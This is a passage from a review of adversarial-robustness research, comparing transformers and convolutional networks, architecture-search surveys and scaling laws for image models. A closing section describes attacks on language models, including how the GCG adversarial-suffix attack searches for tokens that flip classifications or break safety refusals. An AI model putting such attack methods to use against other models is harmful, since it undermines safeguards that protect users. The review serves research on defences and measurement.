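| Attention | Learns to favour the signal patch | Stays almost uniform |
| N × SNR² must be at least of order | 1 | 1 ÷ (target training loss) |
| Training time | Shorter | About M times longer |

With a moderate budget, the perturbations cancel the differences between signal and noise from which attention would learn, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still be robust in both cases. The network fits its training data under attack, and its error under attack on new data is at most

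exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant. The proof assumes very high-dimensional patches, small starting weights and a number of patches that doesn't grow with the dimension. In simulations with 16 patches and a budget of 5% of the signal's length, accuracy under attack was high only when N × SNR² was large enough, as predicted.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has at least 25% error once τ reaches ‖μ‖. But a smaller perturbation, about 0.71‖μ‖, is enough to fool every classifier on at least half of the inputs, as with Min and Vidal's orthogonal subclass centres. The bound above therefore can't hold all the way up to ‖μ‖.

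The theory suggests that starting adversarial training with a small perturbation budget might help, because attention could learn to find the signal before the perturbations grow. But the theorem assumes a fixed budget, and increasing the budget during training added only 0.66 points in Debenedetti and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. The theory also does not establish which architecture is more robust, because it compares transformers with convolutional networks only through earlier papers' bounds on training time.

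### Replacing attention with convolution

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, came closest to isolating the effect of attention. They trained three networks of 22 to 29 million parameters against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. ViT-S keeps the same number of tokens throughout, while ConvNeXt-T reduces the resolution in stages. The third network, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, has the layout of a ViT but uses convolution instead of attention.

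The experiments also varied the stem, the first part of the network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate patches and converts each one in a single step, while a convolutional stem uses several small, overlapping filters. All scores are percentages under AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

| Network | Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
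| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

Replacing attention with convolution in the same layout changes ℓ∞ accuracy by only 0.2 points with a patch stem, but lowers it by 2.2 points with a convolutional stem. Switching from a patch stem to a convolutional stem matters more, adding 4.1 points for ViT-S under ℓ∞ attacks and about 10 or more for all three networks under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which none of them were trained against. Singh and colleagues could not explain the larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 gains.

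The training recipe had the largest effect on ℓ∞ accuracy. Here are the two main architectures, both with convolutional stems, as the group added one improvement after another:

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, weak augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Plus pre-training on clean ImageNet images | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Plus heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
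| Plus 300 epochs instead of 50 | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The lead changes twice, so a study that stopped at the second row would have favoured transformers, and one that stopped at the third would have favoured convolution by 3.5 points. The recipe added 12 to 14 points from the first row to the last, while the final gap between the architectures is 1.4 points. Pre-training accounts for 4.6 points of ConvNeXt-T's gain and 9.9 of ViT-S's. It used no extra images, so the benefit comes from a better starting point. The better starting point may also explain why heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T here but hurt the networks of Debenedetti and colleagues.

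### Attacks in other norms

Which architecture is more robust depends on whether the attacker uses the norm that the networks were trained against. Among larger networks with convolutional stems, trained for 250 epochs against ℓ∞ perturbations, ConvNeXt-B was slightly more accurate than ViT-B under ℓ∞ attacks (56.1% to 54.7%). But ViT-B was more accurate under ℓ2 attacks (56.3% to 49.1%) and ℓ1 attacks (32.1% to 23.3%).

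The network's layout seems to explain this lead better than attention does. A Swin-B transformer from another group scored 56.2%, 47.9% and 23.9% on the same three tests, almost the same as ConvNeXt-B. Both networks reduce the resolution in stages, while ViT-B does not. Among the smaller networks with convolutional stems, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has no such stages, also beat the staged ConvNeXt-T under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. However, Swin-B was trained with a different recipe, so its scores are not a matched comparison.

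In experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues, training directly against ℓ2 perturbations removed the transformers' advantage. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, ConvNeXt-T reached 41.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, XCiT-S12 39.9% and DeiT-S 36.2%, the same ranking as under ℓ∞ training. These networks were small and trained with a different recipe, so the result may not hold for ViT-B with a convolutional stem.

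### Comparisons since 2023

The best published ImageNet results at 4/255 alternated between the two families. A convolutional WideResNet-50-2 held the record with 38.1% until XCiT-L12, a transformer, reached 47.6% in 2022. By 2023, the best ConvNeXt-B reached 56.3%, 0.1 percentage points more than Swin-B.

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit report, shows how much such rankings depend on training. It lists a Swin-B with 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 9 points below the Swin-B that Singh and colleagues tested. Its ResNet-101 scores 41.0%, but the toolkit's basic recipes train transformers for 300 epochs and convolutional networks for 90, so the scores can't isolate the effect of architecture.

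*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers more architectures and tunes the training settings for each combination. It starts from 40 pre-trained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters and adapts them to six small datasets, using adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. It then tests them on clean images, adversarial perturbations in three norms, and corruptions such as noise and blur. Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best, and hybrids of convolution and attention also looked promising. This is good evidence against a general advantage for transformers when training data is scarce, but weaker evidence about convolution itself, because the networks also differ in their pre-training.

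Transformers still do poorly in some recent studies. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) found that ViT-B/16 performed worse than the other architectures under every adversarial training method tested. The paper attributes this to the transformer's noisy gradients and concludes that transformers need specialized adaptations. Mo and colleagues had found that the same architecture fails completely without a cap on its gradients, so the poor results could come from the training recipe as easily as from attention.

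## Surveys of many architectures and model sizes

Matched comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers involve only a few designs each. In surveys, researchers train or test dozens or even thousands of networks, so they can see how widely robustness varies between architectures and whether it rises with size. But the networks in a survey tend to differ in several ways. Larger ones usually have higher clean accuracy and have often been trained on more data, so their size, accuracy or training data could explain their robustness.

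### Clean accuracy or parameters

Mądry and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues both found that larger networks were more robust. Cubuk and colleagues asked whether this was due to the extra parameters or to the higher clean accuracy that came with them. They used neural architecture search, an automated procedure that generates a design, trains it briefly and uses its score to generate better ones.

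One architecture search trained 9,360 networks on CIFAR-10, each for 10 epochs on 25,000 images, with half of every batch perturbed by the one-step least-likely-class attack. A network's robustness score was its accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8 pixel levels. Scores correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of parameters. The researchers suggested that larger networks had seemed more robust in earlier work because they were more accurate.

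Among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack spanned 22 points, but typical architectures differed by much less. The standard deviation was only 2.6 points, and several thousand random draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation would span nearly 20 points.

The scores are also weak evidence because ten epochs is a very short training run, and Kurakin and colleagues had found that training on one-step attacks gives little protection against multi-step ones.

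In a second search, Cubuk and colleagues trained the networks on PGD perturbations instead. They enlarged the winning design and trained it for 100 epochs. Its accuracy under PGD was 17% higher than that of the best design from a search for clean accuracy alone, even though it had fewer parameters (3.5 million against 4.9 million). It also matched the network of Mądry and colleagues under seven-step PGD (50.1% against 50.0%), and its clean accuracy was much higher (93.2% against 87.3%).

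Seven-step PGD is a weak test by current standards. The new network's accuracy was 13.5 points lower under seven-step PGD than under FGSM, while the Mądry network's was only 6.1 points lower, so a stronger attack might have left the new network less accurate than the Mądry network.

### The same 6,466 architectures trained two ways

NAS-Bench-201 is a set of small image networks that share one overall layout and differ only in a repeated building block, called a cell. A cell has six connections, each of which can be a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that copies its input, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, or 6,466 distinct cells once equivalent ones are counted together.

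Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 networks after standard training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, trained the same architectures against seven-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. They trained each one three times on each of three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

They then compared rankings of the architectures using Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with all attacks at 8/255:

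| Ranking of the architectures by | Correlation with their ranking by PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after standard training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after standard training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after standard training | 0.382 |

Clean accuracy, even from standard training, predicted the robustness ranking almost perfectly. This is partly because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and the set includes cells that hardly work, so clean accuracy varies very widely. Among the best networks, the rankings by clean accuracy and by robustness agreed less well.

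The disagreement at the top makes little practical difference, however, because choosing the most accurate network in this family sacrifices almost no robustness. An automated search guided only by clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD. The same search reached 48.1% when guided by PGD accuracy, and the most robust network in the whole set has 48.2%.

### Why the two PGD rankings disagree

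The coefficient of 0.382 seems to show that the architectures most robust after standard training are not the most robust after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues conclude roughly this and warn against using the earlier benchmark to choose an architecture for adversarial training. But the coefficient could also be this low if PGD reduces nearly all the networks with standard training to almost zero accuracy, because their ranking would then depend on a few images.

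Valentim and colleagues gave two architectures standard training and attacked them with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Under attack, one still correctly classified 0.00% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and the other 0.13%. Jung and colleagues found that one of their attacks reduced otherwise accurate networks to less than 20% accuracy even at a budget of 1/255.

Useless networks can distort the ranking further. If all six connections in a cell are set to "nothing", no information passes through the cell and the network always predicts the same class. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore 10% under any attack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, that could rank it above almost every working network.

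The FGSM result also suggests that near-zero scores are the main cause. FGSM is weak enough that the standard networks' scores still vary, and their ranking under FGSM has a correlation of 0.937 with the ranking by robustness after adversarial training. Much of that correlation comes from clean accuracy, which is related to both rankings, but about 0.66 remains after controlling for clean accuracy after standard training.

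FGSM and PGD are different attacks, though, so this is indirect evidence. A better test would rank the standard networks by their accuracy under PGD at 1/255, where their scores are still spread out, and compare that ranking with the one under PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training. Without that test, the figure of 0.382 is poor evidence that the two kinds of training favour different architectures.

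### Architecture at small budgets

Differences between standard networks are clearer at the smaller budget. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at 1/255 from Jung and colleagues. The first row shows the best value in each column among the 6,466 networks, so its entries can come from different networks. The other rows are averages over 100 automated searches.

| Networks | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD | Square Attack |
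|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each column | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |
| Chosen for clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| Chosen for FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |

Choosing networks by their accuracy under FGSM gave nearly the best possible accuracy under that attack, but only 23.18% under the strongest attack in the table. Another network kept 54.02% accuracy under the strongest attack, so FGSM accuracy is a poor guide to which standard networks are most robust. The table doesn't give the clean accuracy of the network that kept 54.02%, so that network may not be useful in practice.

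Parameter count can't explain all of this variation. Jung and colleagues compared 408 architectures whose cells contain exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, so they all have the same number of parameters. Each architecture's accuracy, averaged across the attacks, ranged from about 20% to 41%. The average includes attacks with budgets as small as 0.1/255, which have little effect, so part of the range probably reflects differences in clean accuracy.

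The 20 most robust of these 408 networks mostly placed their two convolutions one after the other, and none had a convolution running directly from the cell's input to its output. After adversarial training, the ten best cells found by Wu and colleagues used 3×3 convolutions for most connections, except that a skip connection did best at the connection with the same number as the direct input-to-output one. The two surveys therefore seem to agree on at least one design detail, although their PGD rankings correlate only weakly.

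Jung and colleagues also tested whether the overall size of the Jacobian, which measures a network's sensitivity to its input, predicts robustness. Networks with smaller Jacobians were more robust under FGSM and under other attacks with small budgets. The relationship broke down at larger budgets, especially for AutoAttack's version of PGD. This fits the first-order rule for the input margin, which is accurate only for small perturbations.

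### A search guided by FGSM

The evolutionary search by Valentim and colleagues tested whether designs selected after standard training are also better after adversarial training. It began with NSGA-Net, a published network of 3.4 million parameters, and ended with one of 26.7 million. The group then trained both networks ten times with each kind of training. These accuracies count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack:

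| Training and attack | NSGA-Net | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, FGSM at 8/255 | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Standard, PGD at 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Standard, PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 47.1% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial, two of AutoAttack's attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 60.8% | 71.0% |

The evolved network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 34.0%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net, using the usual definition that also counts errors on clean images. The search improved accuracy under the attack that guided it, but adversarial training reversed the ranking of the two networks.

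This does not necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.937 in the larger survey, because a correlation across thousands of designs, many of them poor, is weak evidence about the one design with the highest score. Gradient masking may also have raised the evolved network's FGSM score. The group suggests another reason, that the training recipe suited the smaller network better.

The evolved network was more robust to ℓ2 perturbations after both kinds of training, although the search used only ℓ∞ attacks. Some of its advantage may therefore be real. The experiment compared only two architectures, which also differ eightfold in size, so it can't show which feature of the design is responsible.

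### A scaling law for adversarial training

A survey can study size more directly by enlarging a single family of networks under one training recipe. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They used WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million synthetic training images. The image generators varied in quality, measured by FID, a score that is lower for more realistic images and zero for perfect ones.

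They trained the networks with TRADES against ten-step PGD at 8/255, usually showing each synthetic image only once. They then fitted the loss on test images to the formula

loss = A ÷ N^0.24 + B ÷ D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and perturbed images. The constant A is 6.69. For perfect synthetic images, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. For other images, both constants depend on quality:

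B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28), E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. The best generator had an FID of 1.65, which gives B ≈ 7.53 and E ≈ 0.56. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators left out of the fit.

To convert loss to accuracy, the group fitted a straight line:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

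Their most robust network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images. If all the images had come from the best generator, its predicted loss would be

0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

where the three terms come from the limited network size, the limited amount of data, and E. The predicted accuracy is 73.7%. The network's measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The match is slightly lucky, because the straight line is for a PGD attack whose results are usually about a point higher than AutoAttack's, and the group also mixed real images into the training data.

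According to the calculation, increasing model size alone would add little accuracy at this point. Doubling the number of parameters would reduce the first term from 0.059 to 0.050 and raise accuracy by about 0.7 points. Doubling the number of images would add about 0.8 points.

Size can even reduce robustness if total training computation is fixed, because a larger network then trains on fewer images. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network, which reached 71.59%. They conclude that the older network was too large for its data and that, with good synthetic images, size and data should increase at about the same rate.

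This scaling law describes loss on new images and gives no minimum model size, unlike the law of robustness, which gives a minimum size for fitting noisy training data smoothly. It covers only WideResNets on one dataset, so it can't show how other architectures would scale.

### The predicted ceiling

With perfect synthetic images and unlimited size and data, the loss would fall to 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy. With the best existing generator, the ceiling would be about 84%. The group also tried a formula in which poor image quality limits the benefit of more data. Under that formula, the remaining loss for perfect images is 0.52, or about 87% accuracy.

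These ceilings are extrapolations. Small changes in the fitted curve move them by several points, and the straight line for accuracy is based on networks far below 90%. Estimates of the computation needed to reach 90% are even more sensitive to such details. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their record network needed. But if the ceiling is about 87%, as in the second formula, no amount of computation would be enough.

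Some error may remain even with unlimited data because some perturbed images no longer show the object in their label. Three members of the research team tested this by classifying the 2,629 test images on which the record network had failed under AutoAttack. They were right on about 64% of them. If people would also classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the first predicted ceiling.

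The group judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that neither the people nor GPT-4 could reliably identify the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

This is good evidence that a perturbation budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what a CIFAR-10 image appears to show. The close agreement between 90.46% and the ceiling is less convincing, because it depends on three people who already knew the project and on perturbations designed to fool a network rather than a person. An attack designed against human vision would presumably lower human accuracy further.

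### The current record and the link with clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench has risen slightly. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* listed MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust network, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published a month earlier, puts the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, probably because the paper uses an older version of the leaderboard. Both networks are WideResNets with the same depth and width, so size does not explain the newer one's lead of about 1.6 points.

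All 98 networks in this *VanillaBench* category date from 2024 or earlier. The leaderboard record has therefore changed little in two years, although groups may have obtained better results without submitting them.

The leaderboard also provides a survey of adversarially trained networks. For each category, the table compares the clean accuracy of all the networks with that of the ten most robust. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy from an ordinary network of the same architecture, where that figure was available.

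| Dataset and budget | Networks | Average clean accuracy, all | Average clean accuracy, ten most robust | Difference from ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 93.65% | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 93.80% | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 74.87% | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 77.94% | −8.52 points |

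Adversarially trained networks are more robust than normally trained networks of the same architecture, but less accurate on clean images. Among adversarially trained networks, the most robust are also more accurate than average on clean images. Neither pattern shows that changing a network's clean accuracy would change its robustness.

Size and data could produce the second pattern by improving both kinds of accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, for example, is larger than most and was trained on far more images. A leaderboard can't separate these causes, because research groups combine large networks, large datasets and good training recipes.

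### Size and data in ordinary image networks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, extended the question of size to 36 published image networks. The networks have between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Almost all of this training was on ordinary images, not adversarial ones. The group reports that the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors, falls with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

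attack success rate (%) ≈ 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size thus lowers the rate by about 13 points. For a ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters, the formula gives 42%.

The attacks are quite different from those in the CIFAR-10 scaling study. The success rate is an average over six categories: random changes in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, manipulated objects, natural corruptions such as blur, and drawings or other artistic versions of an object. None of these attacks uses the network's gradients, and the changes have no size limit. The masks and corruptions follow fixed patterns, so, like the random colour changes, they don't target each network's weakest point.

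The result therefore mainly concerns robustness to visible changes and unfamiliar images. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that someone would need to repeat the survey with gradient-based attacks to see whether the trend holds there too. The trend may not hold, since Shao and colleagues found the larger of two ordinary vision transformers less robust under AutoAttack.

Even for visible changes, the survey can't isolate the effect of size, because larger networks tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59 on a logarithmic scale). When data was considered alone, a tenfold increase was associated with a success rate about 3.2 points lower. In a formula that includes both size and data, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of size was still 12.5 points.

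This adjustment accounts for the amount of data but not for its quality, the architecture or the training method. Attacks on the largest DINOv2 network succeeded only 10.3% of the time, about half the 19.9% that the formula for size predicts. The network learned from 142 million carefully selected images, far fewer than some less robust networks did.

The DINOv2 family gives better evidence about size, because its four networks are listed with the same training dataset and range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The larger networks were more robust. But training can make up for small size. After three epochs of training on masked images, a ResNet-50 was one of the two networks that came closest to human accuracy on such images. Its robustness carried over to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours.

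### Size without adversarial training in language models

Attacks on language models change text instead of pixels, so researchers measure an attack's strength by the computation it uses or the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it adds. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families. They turned most of the models into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review is positive.

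Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It repeatedly uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens and keeps the best one. A second attack adds random tokens, and a third builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients. The group counts an attack as successful only if the model classified the original text correctly.

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to decide which of two words was longer. The trend was even less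 clear for Qwen2.5, though the group tested fewer sizes of it.

Clean accuracy doesn't explain why robustness improved with size in the Pythia models on film reviews but not on word length. Between the smallest and largest models, clean accuracy rose from about 86% to 96% on the reviews and from about 88% to 96% on word length. The link Cubuk and colleagues found between clean accuracy and robustness in image networks therefore doesn't extend to these language models in any simple way.

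Size did consistently help Qwen2.5 models that had already received safety training to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from such training, which would fit their experiments with adversarial training. But refusal was also the only task in which the models generated text, so comparing it with the other tasks doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

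### Attack and defence compute

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 new texts, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

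Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to reach the same level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. A larger model that started out more robust kept its lead during training but did not widen it.

Training against adversarial suffixes also protected larger models considerably when the attacker instead inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, but it helped small models less. It did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the tokens at the beginning.

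The group measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation forces the attacker to double theirs. The slopes were below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

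This favours the attacker when the model size stays fixed. But attacks on larger models needed more compute at every level of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that attackers keep using similar methods. A more efficient attack would reduce the compute attackers need at every model size, as more efficient adversarial training would for defenders.
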